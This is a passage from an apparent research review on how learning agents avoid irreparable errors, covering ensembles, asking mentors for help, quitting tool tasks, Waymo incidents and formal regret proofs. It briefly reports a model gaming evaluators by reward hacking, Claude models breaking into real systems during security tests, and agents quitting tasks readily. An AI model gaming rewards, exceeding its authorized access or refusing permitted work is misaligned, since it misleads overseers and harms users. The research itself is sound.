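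*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) applied the same method to a simulated robot that waters plants but receives rewards in only one half of a room. With a single reward model, the robot generalized to the other half and correctly watered ordinary plants there. The same generalization led it to water cacti there about as often, although they looked different and watering them was harmful.

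To test caution, Mohammedalamen and Bowling put cacti in both halves and five new kinds of plant in the half without rewards. They used 500 reward models. The ordinary robot watered one new kind about 4 times per episode, and the 1-of-10 robot about 0.8 times. The ordinary robot rarely or never watered the other four kinds, so most of the evidence comes from one kind of plant. The cautious robots watered ordinary plants 16% to 30% more often than the ordinary robot, so they were not simply less active. But nobody had decided whether the new plants needed water, so the experiment cannot show whether holding back was right.

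### When all the models are wrong together

The method can fail if all the networks make the same mistake. In the digit task, the cautious agent often classified the letters o, s and z as 0, 5 and 2 without asking for help. That is reasonable when the only possible answers are digits, but it would be an error when reading a license plate.

The preference for small weights, which makes the networks agree about help, can also cause another shared error when a danger was absent from training. Suppose the coffee robot has an input that is 1 when a vase is in its way and 0 otherwise. If the input was always 0 in training, the data provide no reason to give it any weight, and a strong enough preference for small weights shrinks its influence toward zero in every network. A vase in the robot's way would then have little or no effect on any network's output.

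*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that disagreement among judges cannot reveal an error they all share. The paper studies groups of AI judges that score written answers, but the argument is general. A judge's score is the true quality of an answer plus an error. If the true quality were lower and every judge's error were higher by the same amount, all the scores would stay the same. Only information from outside the group, or an additional assumption, can distinguish the two cases.

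More models do not solve the problem either. If J models have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the models' average is 0.525σ² for 20 models and 0.500σ² for 2,000. Choosing the most pessimistic model does not help if even that one is too optimistic.

Shared errors caused harm in an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), where a language model learned to solve math problems with rewards from several evaluator models. After an initial improvement, its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, because it had found faulty ways of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) points out that ensemble members often come from the same base model and may therefore share mistakes. The 2,000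 networks in the digit task also shared the same data and design, and differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples.

One remedy is to make the networks differ more. *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) adds a second network with fixed random weights to each member of an ensemble for driving. Training compensates for the random network's output on familiar data but not necessarily elsewhere, so the members should disagree more about new situations. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) uses the same technique. The technique makes accidental agreement less likely, but it cannot distinguish two situations that look the same to every network.

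Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, replace the ensemble with a measure of how much training data resembles the new input. One network turns each input into a list of numbers. Each training example then counts for between 0 and 1, depending on how close its list is to that of the new input, and these counts add up to the evidence e. The nearby examples also give an estimate p̂ of the probabilities of the possible outcomes. The method treats every distribution p as plausible if

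KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ log(1/α) / e,

where α sets how plausible a distribution has to be. It then chooses the prediction that does best under the worst plausible distribution.

Suppose all the nearby examples were harmless and α is 0.05. The probability of harm could then be at most about 1% with evidence of 300, but as high as 63% with evidence of 3. An agent using this method can therefore be cautious about a danger it has never seen, if the danger looks different enough from the training data. Löhr and colleagues report that the method reliably avoided catastrophic decisions in classification and reinforcement learning, with little loss in average performance. The method would still miss ice if the network placed icy and dry roads close together.

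### Uncertain rewards in a predictable world

Mohammedalamen and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches the best k-of-N policy as the number of rounds grows, including for tasks with no fixed end. "Best" here means best according to the reward models, so the proof offers no protection if they are all wrong. The guarantee is also weak for short runs. In the digit task, with 100 rounds and 95% confidence, the bound allows an error of about 1.6, although rewards lie between 0 and 1. The policies' measured values leveled off quickly, which is better evidence that 100 rounds were enough.

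The method takes a lot of computation. Each experiment with images took about 50 hours on a graphics processor. In the driving task, training the 2,000 networks took 833 processor hours, and 100 rounds of policy improvement took about three minutes. A real car could not wait three minutes after meeting a new obstacle, so its policy would have to be ready beforehand.

The most serious limitation is that only the rewards are uncertain. The agent receives the correct transition probabilities of the new world and plans with them. In the driving task, it knew exactly how the car would move and where obstacles could appear, and the only unknown was the penalty for a collision. In the hard version of the problem, the agent would not have this knowledge. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) also seeks the best worst-case policy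 when some rewards can never be observed, but its agent learns through exploration, which may itself be dangerous. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent applies a worst-case rule to whole models of the world, including the transitions.

Adding uncertain transitions to the k-of-N method is difficult because the agent's best action then depends on its history as well as its current state. An agent driving a car, for example, can learn from a skid that the road may be slippery. Chen and Bowling's test problem, a simplified version of diabetes treatment, had 9 states, 3 actions and 3 decisions per day. The policy has to cover 27 combinations of state and time if only the rewards are uncertain, but 6,813 possible histories if the transitions are uncertain too. With ten decisions per day, there would be 90 combinations and about 71 trillion histories.

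## When should an agent stop or ask for help?

Under the usual rule, an agent follows its learned policy as long as some measure of its uncertainty stays below a threshold. Above the threshold, it hands control to a mentor, which may be a person or another program, or switches to a simple fallback policy that is probably harmless, such as braking. Plaut prefers this rule to constant supervision because one person could then look after many agents.

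Each request for help takes up the mentor's time, and the agent may get no work done while it waits. Waiting can also be dangerous. For example, a moving car may reach a hazard before a person has understood the scene. Plaut therefore recommends that the agent act cautiously until help arrives, so even an agent with a mentor usually needs a fallback.

In principle, these costs determine the threshold. If a mistake costs H, a request costs c and the mentor is always right, the agent should ask whenever the probability of a mistake is above c/H. If a request costs 1 dollar and a crash costs 100,000, the car should ask at any risk above 1 in 100,000. But an agent in an unfamiliar situation cannot estimate such a small probability reliably. Researchers usually try many thresholds instead, and compare how much help the agent uses and how well it performs at each one.

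*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) combines reward and the use of help in one score. For every step that the mentor controls, it subtracts α·R̄ from the reward, where R̄ is the mentor's average reward per step and α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the penalty. If the mentor earns 10 points in 100 steps, R̄ is 0.1. An agent that lets the mentor control all 100 steps then loses 4 points and scores 6 if α is 0.4, and scores 0 if α is 1.

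Researchers have proved that, under strong assumptions, an agent can ask for help less and less often as it learns. We need experiments to find out whether real agents ask at the right moments.

### A coin in the wrong place

The best-studied case is from the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the wall at the end.

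Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent ask a mentor for help in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. The mentor was a second agent that had trained with coins in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its action for that step only. The agent earned 10 points on a level if its character reached the coin and none otherwise.

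Trinh and colleagues first had the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. They tried five measures of uncertainty, including the probability of its most likely action and the entropy over all its actions. They set the thresholds using ordinary levels. For example, the agent might ask whenever its most likely action had a lower probability than in 80% of training steps, which made it ask on about 20% of steps.

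The agent collected more coins with any of the five measures than with no help, and none of the measures was significantly better than the others. But the agent rarely asked for help when it met the coin in the middle of the level. It asked mostly after it had reached the wall, so it had usually made its mistake before it asked.

They then tried Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that trains a network to map ordinary observations close to a single point and scores a new observation by its distance from that point. One version used the game's images, where the coin takes up very few pixels, and barely improved on the action measures. Another used the features that the agent's policy network computes from each image, and did better.

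Yet an agent that asked for help at random, with the same fixed probability at every step, clearly beat the five action measures and did about as well as the detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests often come early in the level, when the mentor can still guide the character to the coin.

To find out how much better an agent could do, they trained two programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. A deployed agent could not use such a program, because training it requires having the new situations in advance. Both programs did much better than every other method, and better than the mentor playing alone. The one that saw the images asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that saw only the agent's features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, because it had learned to ask near ledges, where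 the coin often lay.

The agent's features may represent the coin weakly. Trinh and colleagues conclude that they do not represent it at all, which is plausible because running to the right was enough to earn the reward in training. But Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that ignored the coin would miss it, allowing for accidental collisions, and their agents missed it less often. This was true even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training, so the coin seems to have influenced those agents somewhat.

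More varied training would prevent this particular failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in new levels. But designers can vary the coin's position in training only once they know it may move.

### When the mentor takes over for good

In a 2026 follow-up that Plaut describes, Czempin and colleagues changed the setup so that once the agent asked for help, the mentor kept control until the end of the level, as it probably should when the stakes are high. They plotted how often the agent asked for help against its average return (total reward per level).

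A straight line on this plot shows what an agent can achieve without any judgment. Suppose the agent decides at the start of each level, with probability p, to let the mentor play all of it. Its average return is then

(1 − p) · G_agent + p · G_mentor,

where G_agent and G_mentor are the returns that each would earn alone. If these are 8.4 and 9.4, for instance, handing over half the levels earns 8.9. A method for deciding when to ask is useful only if its results lie above this line.

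The two best methods were very simple. With MaxProb, the agent asks for help when the probability of its most likely action falls below a threshold. With the other, which Czempin and colleagues call Heuristic, the agent asks with a fixed probability q at every step. Ensembles and Deep SVDD did not beat the straight line. According to Plaut, even the best methods had only moderate success.

Plaut suggests that the more sophisticated detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than they usually face. Ensembles may also fail because all their members learned that running to the right was correct.

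Heuristic uses no information about the game, but it succeeds because its requests come mostly in levels that are going badly, and the mentor can still go back for the coin. An agent that picks up the coin finishes the level early, while one that misses it can stay at the wall until time runs out. If the chance of a request at each step is q, the chance of at least one request within n steps is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 0.005, this is 22% for a level that lasts 50 steps and 92% for one that lasts 500.

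The same reasoning may explain why action confidence did well here after doing worse than random asking in the earlier experiment. A request at the wall now brings a mentor who stays until the level ends, instead of help for only one step.

All this depends on the wall being harmless. If touching it at step 50 killed the character, an agent with q at 0.005 would die without having asked for help in 78% of levels. Likewise, a car that drives past the right house can wait at the end of the street for someone to correct it, but a robot that throws away the wrong medicine may not be able to undo the mistake. Plaut acknowledges this limitation and proposes a version of CoinRun in which reaching the wrong goal kills the agent.

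Danesh and colleagues provide broader evidence that no existing method is reliable. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid worlds, video games and a simulated robot arm. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of the best policy the researchers could find by training on the test tasks.

They also worked on how to choose a threshold before the agent has met the mentor or the new tasks. They train a deliberately weak agent on a few of the training tasks, let the ordinary agent act as its mentor, and keep the asking rule that works best for this pair. The weak agent should be about as bad at the training tasks as the ordinary agent will be at the new ones, so engineers need to know roughly how badly the ordinary agent will do, which nobody knows beforehand in the hard version of the problem.

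### Asking to be rescued

*When to Ask for Help* studies robots that practice on their own and sometimes get into a state they cannot leave, for example by pushing an object off the table. Its method, PAINT, trains a classifier to estimate whether the robot could still return to where it started. When the estimate falls below 0.5, the robot calls a person, who resets the scene and labels the robot's recent states as reversible or irreversible.

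The person needs to label only a few states in each recording. Once a robot is in an irreversible state, all later states are irreversible too, so the person can label the middle state first, then repeat this in the half that contains the turning point. About ten labels are enough for a recording of 1,000 steps. In a simulated maze with trenches, 3,260 labels covered 200,000 states. A simulated running robot that could land on its back needed about 8,700 labels, while a method that labels every step used 3 million. In two tasks moving objects on a table, the robot called for help only 80 times during training in one and 124 times in the other.

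This saves the person from watching the robot constantly, but it does not help with a danger the robot has never encountered. The classifier learns from irreversible states the robot has already entered, and it needs thousands of labels from someone who can recognize them. The robot also calls for help after it is stuck. That is early enough if a mug has rolled out of reach, because a person can put it back, but too late if the mug has broken. PAINT can also let the robot act at random for a while after it asks for help, to collect more examples of irreversible states. This sped up learning in the maze but would be dangerous on a real road.

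### Language models that may quit

Some agents are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, such as a bank account or an email program. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether such agents become safer if they may quit a task. They used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model imitates the tools and steers events toward possible accidents. Another model scores the agent from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

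In these tasks, the user means well but gives instructions that leave out something important. In one, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the standard prompt, the agent sent the Bitcoin to the first one.

Bonagiri and colleagues ran 12 models on every task with each of three prompts. The first did not mention quitting, and the second allowed it. The third required the agent to quit if it could not rule out harm from any action it might take, or if it needed more information to act safely. It also ruled out quitting if the agent could take a safe action or safely find out more. A researcher who did not know about ToolEmu wrote the list of reasons to quit.

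When the prompt merely allowed quitting, average safety rose by 0.17. In the Bitcoin task, the agent noticed the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. With the third prompt, it stopped and asked which address was right. Across all models, this prompt raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The table shows the effect on six of the models.

| Model | Safety, standard prompt | Safety, told when to quit | Helpfulness, standard prompt | Helpfulness, told when to quit | Tasks quit |
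|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 | 1.30 | 1.05 | 0.92 | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 2% |

The averages combine two different patterns. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The six open-weight models gained only 0.15 in safety, and their helpfulness rose slightly.

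Claude 4 Sonnet remained almost as helpful even though it quit nearly three quarters of the tasks. One reason is that its helpfulness score had little room to fall. Most models scored about 1 or less with the standard prompt, and a score of 1 means only a small chance that the agent did what the user wanted. The scoring instructions also give credit for clearly explaining why the agent cannot finish. Quitting this often would probably reduce helpfulness much more on tasks that agents usually do well.

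The safety score also favors quitting. An agent gets the full 3 points if none of the actions it carried out was risky, so one that quits at once always gets full points. The score does not count harm from failing to act. For example, ToolEmu's tools include an emergency dispatch system, and an agent that quit before sending an ambulance could still get all 3 points.

Another problem is that the third prompt both allows the agent to quit and instructs it to act carefully and safely, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Plaut, who supervised the study, says the team plans to add a prompt that mentions safety but not quitting. Quitting does not seem to explain all of the improvement in the published results. With the third prompt, Llama 3.3 70B quit 3 of the 144 tasks, which could raise its average safety by at most 0.06, but the average rose by 0.12. With the second prompt, it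 never quit and still gained 0.10. These small gains could be due to chance, or the extra instructions may have made the model more careful in general.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The closest later work is *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that pairs each task an agent should carry out with a similar one it should decline. An agent that always quit would do well on the tasks it should decline and fail all the others. ToolEmu has no such pairs, so it cannot measure whether an agent quits too readily. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), a study of how attackers can force agents to refuse, describes AgentAbstain as 263 paired tasks in 42 simulated environments. An automatic check determines whether the agent took the critical action.

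The option to quit does not help an agent that dismisses warning signs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reported that Claude models broke into real systems during security tests after discounting evidence that their surroundings were real.

### When a whole fleet asks at once

Waymo's driverless taxis, which can ask remote workers for help, test the rule on a large scale outside the laboratory. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to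 the congestion.

City officials describe more serious consequences. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that over 1,500 of the cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage.

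The cars already had a sensible rule for dark signals, but the supply of remote help was the weak point. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote workers it has for each car, so the numbers below are invented to illustrate how quickly a queue can grow. Suppose ten workers each take one minute per request, so together they can answer 600 an hour. On an ordinary day with 200 requests an hour, cars hardly wait. If an outage raises this to 900, the backlog grows by 300 every hour, and after one hour a new request takes half an hour to reach a worker.

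When self-driving cars run the same software in the same city, a situation that makes one unsure can make hundreds unsure at once. A company that plans for the average number of requests for help will therefore have too few workers when it needs them most.

The outage also showed that stopping is not always safe. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Other drivers can usually get around one stopped car, but several together can block a street. Engineers who test a fallback on a single car will miss this effect.

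Where an agent stops also matters. Waymo eventually suspended its service and directed the cars to pull over and park. That is a better fallback than waiting in a traffic lane, but it requires the car to keep driving for a while. Similarly, a software agent that withdraws money from one account but stops before depositing it in another may leave the user worse off than if it had finished or never started.

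After the outage, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power failures so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This reduces the need for help in the next outage, but it does not add workers to help when the cars meet another situation that Waymo did not foresee. Waymo also told the hearing that it had set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first.

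### Closed lanes on the freeway

In 2026, California banned Waymo's cars from state freeways after they had kept going instead of stopping. On November 5, three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports repeated incidents of this kind. In a widely shared video, another Waymo car tried to pass a traffic break, in which police vehicles hold back the cars behind them.

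On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere in the United States. It had offered freeway rides in five areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

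During the outage, Waymo's cars waited too long at intersections they could have crossed, and at the freeway closures they drove on when they should not have. A single uncertainty threshold would make it hard to avoid both errors. However, there is no evidence that the changes Waymo made after the outage caused the freeway incidents. News reports do not establish whether the cars failed to recognize the closures or recognized them and responded badly.

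Stopping at once might also have been the wrong response. A car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops inside a work zone may block the crew's vehicles. Changing lanes or taking an exit before the closure would have been safer, but that requires a detector that notices the closure in time and a fallback designed for freeways.

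## What can be proved about avoiding irreparable errors?

Unlike an experiment, a proof can cover situations nobody tested, as long as its assumptions hold. The main proofs about avoiding irreparable errors differ in how the agent gets information it cannot safely collect by trial and error.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to a state where it earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the other to a state where it earns 0. It can never leave either state. Plaut calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

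No learner can guarantee the right choice. Two worlds can differ only in which action leads to Heaven. If the agent has observed nothing that tells them apart, it picks action 1 with the same probability p in both. The wrong choice loses T − 1 over T steps, so the agent's expected loss is (1 − p)(T − 1) in the world where action 1 is right and p(T − 1) in the other. These add up to T − 1, so at least one is (T − 1)/2 or more. In the worst case, the agent can do no better than flip a coin, which loses about 500 on average over 1,000 steps.

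Most learning theory assumes that the agent can recover from any error, for example because someone resets it from time to time. If some errors are irreparable, the agent needs other protection, such as advance knowledge of what is safe, a mentor, or a harmless way to decline to act.

### Small risks over many rounds

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies an agent with a mentor. In each of T rounds, the agent observes a situation x and either chooses an action y itself or asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. The paper calls any irreparable error a catastrophe. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that a round passes without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds is therefore the product of the payoffs.

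With a payoff of 0.999 in every round, the agent gets through 1,000 rounds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise this to 99%, it would need a payoff of about 0.99999 per round. Ordinary learning theory usually requires only that the average loss per round shrink toward zero, which is too weak here. For example, if the risk per round is 1/√T in a run of T rounds, it shrinks as runs get longer. But in a run of a million rounds it is still 0.1% per round, so the run almost certainly ends in catastrophe.

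Plaut and colleagues therefore want the agent's total *regret* to approach zero. They define it as

R = log ∏ μ(x_t, π^m(x_t)) − log ∏ μ(x_t, y_t),

where π^m is the mentor's policy. If R is close to zero, the agent is almost as likely as the mentor to avoid catastrophe. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality one sees whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was.

The agent also needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. The assumption of *local generalization* provides one:

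|μ(x, π^m(x)) − μ(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

An action that the mentor chose in situation x′ is almost as safe in a similar situation x as the mentor's own choice there. If L is 2 and the situations are 0.01 apart, reusing the action from x′ adds at most two percentage points of risk.

### A world with too many rules

Plaut and colleagues prove that even with a perfectly safe mentor and local generalization, if the agent asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds as T grows, the probability of catastrophe approaches 1 in the worst case. To rule this out in every possible world, the agent would have to keep asking in some fixed share of all rounds (a linear rate).

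In the proof, a situation is a number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. This range is divided into f equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which action is right there. The right action carries no risk, and the risk of the wrong action rises from zero at the edges of the section to L/(2f) in the middle. The agent cannot use the mentor's answer in one section to work out the right action in another, so it has to guess in any section where it has not asked.

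Suppose T is a million, L is 1, and the agent asks 100 times. The proof uses 10,000 sections, and at least 99% of them contain no questions. The agent guesses wrong in about half the rounds, and each wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Over about 500,000 wrong actions, the probability of avoiding catastrophe falls to about e^(−12.5), or 4 in a million.

This argument requires the number of sections to grow with T, so the mentor's policy becomes more complex in longer runs. A positive result is possible if the policy's complexity is limited.

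### When asking less often is enough

The *VC dimension* of a set of policies is one measure of its complexity. When policies choose between two actions, it is the largest number of situations in which the set can produce every possible combination of choices. The set of all rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than c meters" has VC dimension 1, because no such rule brakes for the farther of two obstacles but not for the nearer one.

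Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set with a finite VC dimension, and that situations are not too concentrated in any small region. Alternatively, the set can have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure that allows an adversary to choose the situations. Under either condition, they prove that both the regret and the share of rounds with questions approach zero as T grows. Their algorithm works roughly as follows:

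1. Give each candidate policy a weight. Now and then, ask the mentor at random, and lower the weight of each policy that would have acted differently.
2. In each round, pick a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
3. Find the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor chose that action.
4. If that situation is farther away than a threshold, ask the mentor and record the answer. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

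The weights limit how often the agent acts differently from the mentor, and the distance check limits how much risk each difference can add. If a single number describes each situation and the run lasts a million rounds, the proof limits the agent to about 100 wrong actions, leaving out constants and logarithms. The distance threshold is 0.0001, so if L is 1, each wrong action adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, and all of them together add at most about 0.01.

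The proof must also show that the agent doesn't ask too often. A bounded region can hold only a limited number of situations that all lie farther apart than the threshold. Two recorded situations with the same answer can lie closer together only if the agent proposed a wrong action in the later one, and the weights limit how often this happens. Recorded situations with different answers can also lie close together, but this at most doubles the number because there are only two possible answers. In the example, the agent may ask in about 100,000 rounds, or 10% of them.

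Plaut and colleagues prove that avoiding catastrophe is impossible without local generalization or a similar assumption, even when the mentor's policy is very simple. Without it, the mentor might choose a different action in just one of many small sections of the input space, and a single wrong action there could be fatal. An agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds will probably never ask in that section.

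### When actions change what comes next

That result covers only the risk of catastrophe. A car that never leaves its garage can avoid catastrophe but is useless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to rewards in MDPs where some states are impossible to leave and nobody resets the agent.

Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same state but may later reach different ones. This definition compares the agent with the mentor, who need not be optimal, because the agent learns only from the mentor's answers. Some earlier work instead compared the agent's actions with the best ones available from its current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell acts perfectly, because all its remaining actions are equally bad. Under the new definition, if the mentor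 goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the regret is T − 1.

Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the number of questions can be *sublinear* in T, meaning that both grow more slowly than the number of steps. As T grows, the agent therefore loses less reward per step compared with the mentor and asks less often. Sublinear regret also limits irreparable errors. If the agent had a fixed 1% chance of falling into Hell at the start while the mentor went to Heaven, its expected regret would be about 0.01T, which is linear. The chance of such an error must therefore approach zero as T grows.

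The proof converts one kind of algorithm into another in three stages:

- It starts with a standard algorithm that sees the right answer in every round, and adapts it to see only the answers to occasional random questions.
- It adds the rule of asking in unfamiliar situations, which makes the algorithm avoid catastrophe.
- It shows that any algorithm with this guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without further changes.

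The last stage works because the agent never observes payoffs. The agent's guarantee therefore holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including those that describe how likely the world is to enter particular states, so the agent reaches states with nearly the same probabilities as the mentor. If these probabilities differ by at most δ in total, the agent loses at most roughly δT in reward over T steps. With a δ of 0.001 and a million steps, this is about 1,000.

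Earlier proofs of this kind with a mentor covered only worlds with finitely many states, where an agent with enough time could ask about each one. The new proof allows infinitely many, but both the regret and the number of questions grow almost as fast as T if it takes many numbers to describe a state. With n numbers, both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table shows what share of T this is, leaving out constants and logarithms.

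| Numbers per state | A million steps | A billion steps | A trillion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 3.2% | 1% |
| 5 | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% | 29% |

With 1,000 numbers, far fewer than in an ordinary camera image, the share would still be about 99% after a trillion steps. But the agent in the proof starts with no knowledge. Plaut and colleagues expect that recorded data could improve the bounds significantly, because the agent would not have to learn everything from the mentor.

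The algorithm may also need too much computation. The 2025 version gives a weight to each policy in a finite approximation of the whole set. This approximation can contain up to (41/ε)^d policies, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the precision. For d = 10 and ε = 0.0001, that limit is about 10⁵⁶. Plaut and colleagues say the newer algorithm is not ready for practical use either, and suggest looking for ways to avoid listing every policy.

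### Declining to act

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor. In each round, the agent either *commits* (follows its learned policy) or *abstains*, which always earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent observes a noisy reward if it commits and learns nothing if it abstains. Regret is now the loss compared with making the better choice in every round.

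They describe each situation as a point and place the most familiar one at the origin, where committing earns a positive reward. They assume that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the reward at the origin is 1 and L is 2, the reward at distance r is at least 1 − 2r, so committing is harmless within a distance of 0.5. At a distance of 3, committing might earn 1 or lose as much as 5.

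Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary. If very distant situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite, an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret.

Caution also has limits. Suppose every situation is at distance T. In one possible world, committing always earns 1, and in another it earns 1 − LT. An agent that always abstains misses a total reward of T in the first world, and an agent that commits even once loses LT − 1 in the second. As in the Heaven or Hell problem, no agent can guarantee sublinear regret in both worlds.

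The algorithm therefore explores only within a distance of ln T from the origin and abstains beyond it. It divides the inner region into small cells and commits in each cell until the average reward there is so low that, even allowing for noise and differences within the cell, committing must be harmful. From then on, it abstains in that cell.

The region's radius increases with the planned length of the run, from 6.9 for a thousand rounds to 13.8 for a million. The region does not grow as the agent gains experience within a run, although the agent rules out more and more cells inside it. Liaw and Plaut suggest that finding a cell where committing is good could justify expanding the region around that cell, but their algorithm does not do this.

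The radius of 13.8 is far larger than the harmless distance of 0.5. Committing near the edge of the region could lose almost 27 in a single round. The proof allows for this because 27 is small compared with the million the agent could earn in total. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a run of fixed length, because a long enough run can make up for any loss. This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, since a fatal crash does not become acceptable because the car will make many more trips.

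The proof also assumes that situations are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same distribution regardless of what happened before. Average rewards from earlier rounds therefore predict later ones in the same cell, and a bad decision does not lead to worse situations. As T grows, a smaller share of situations also falls outside the growing region, so the agent loses less per round by abstaining there. How fast this share shrinks depends on the distribution. If the chance of a situation beyond distance r is e^(−r), only about one in a million lies beyond 13.8, compared with about 7% if that chance is 1/r.

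A moving car does not meet i.i.d. situations, because its own actions help determine what it meets next.

Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee can be weak. If each situation is described by one number, the bound on the loss over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3)(ln T)², plus the loss from abstaining outside the region. Ignoring constants, the first term is about 1.9 million for a million rounds, while an agent that always abstains loses at most one million. For a billion rounds, the first term falls to about 43% of the most that always abstaining could lose.

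### A pessimist with many models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use probabilities over models of the world instead of distances between situations. Their agent starts with a possibly infinite list of models, weights each one by its probability, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it makes observations. It takes the most probable models until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β, and chooses the policy whose worst-case performance across these models is best.

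If the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and β is 0.95, the agent considers the first three models. A higher β makes the agent more pessimistic. It defers to a mentor if the mentor might do sufficiently better, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor chooses the action.

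The safety proof uses an imaginary copy of the true model. The copy makes the same predictions until some event E happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can favor the true model over the copy, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. If β is high enough, the copy remains among the models the agent considers. Any policy that would cause E next therefore has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another policy or defers.

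Nobody has to describe E to the agent or even know that E is possible. If E is a catastrophe that the mentor would never cause, it will probably never happen. This is close to what the hard version of the problem requires. The probability that the guarantee fails is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the true model's initial weight and c is the copy's initial weight divided by w. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, β must be at least 0.99999 to keep this probability below 1%.

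The agent would be just as cautious about good events that have never happened. For example, it may defer to the mentor before entering a street it has never driven on. But it does more than copy the mentor. If the mentor flips a coin between two actions and one earns more reward, the agent learns to choose that one more than half the time.

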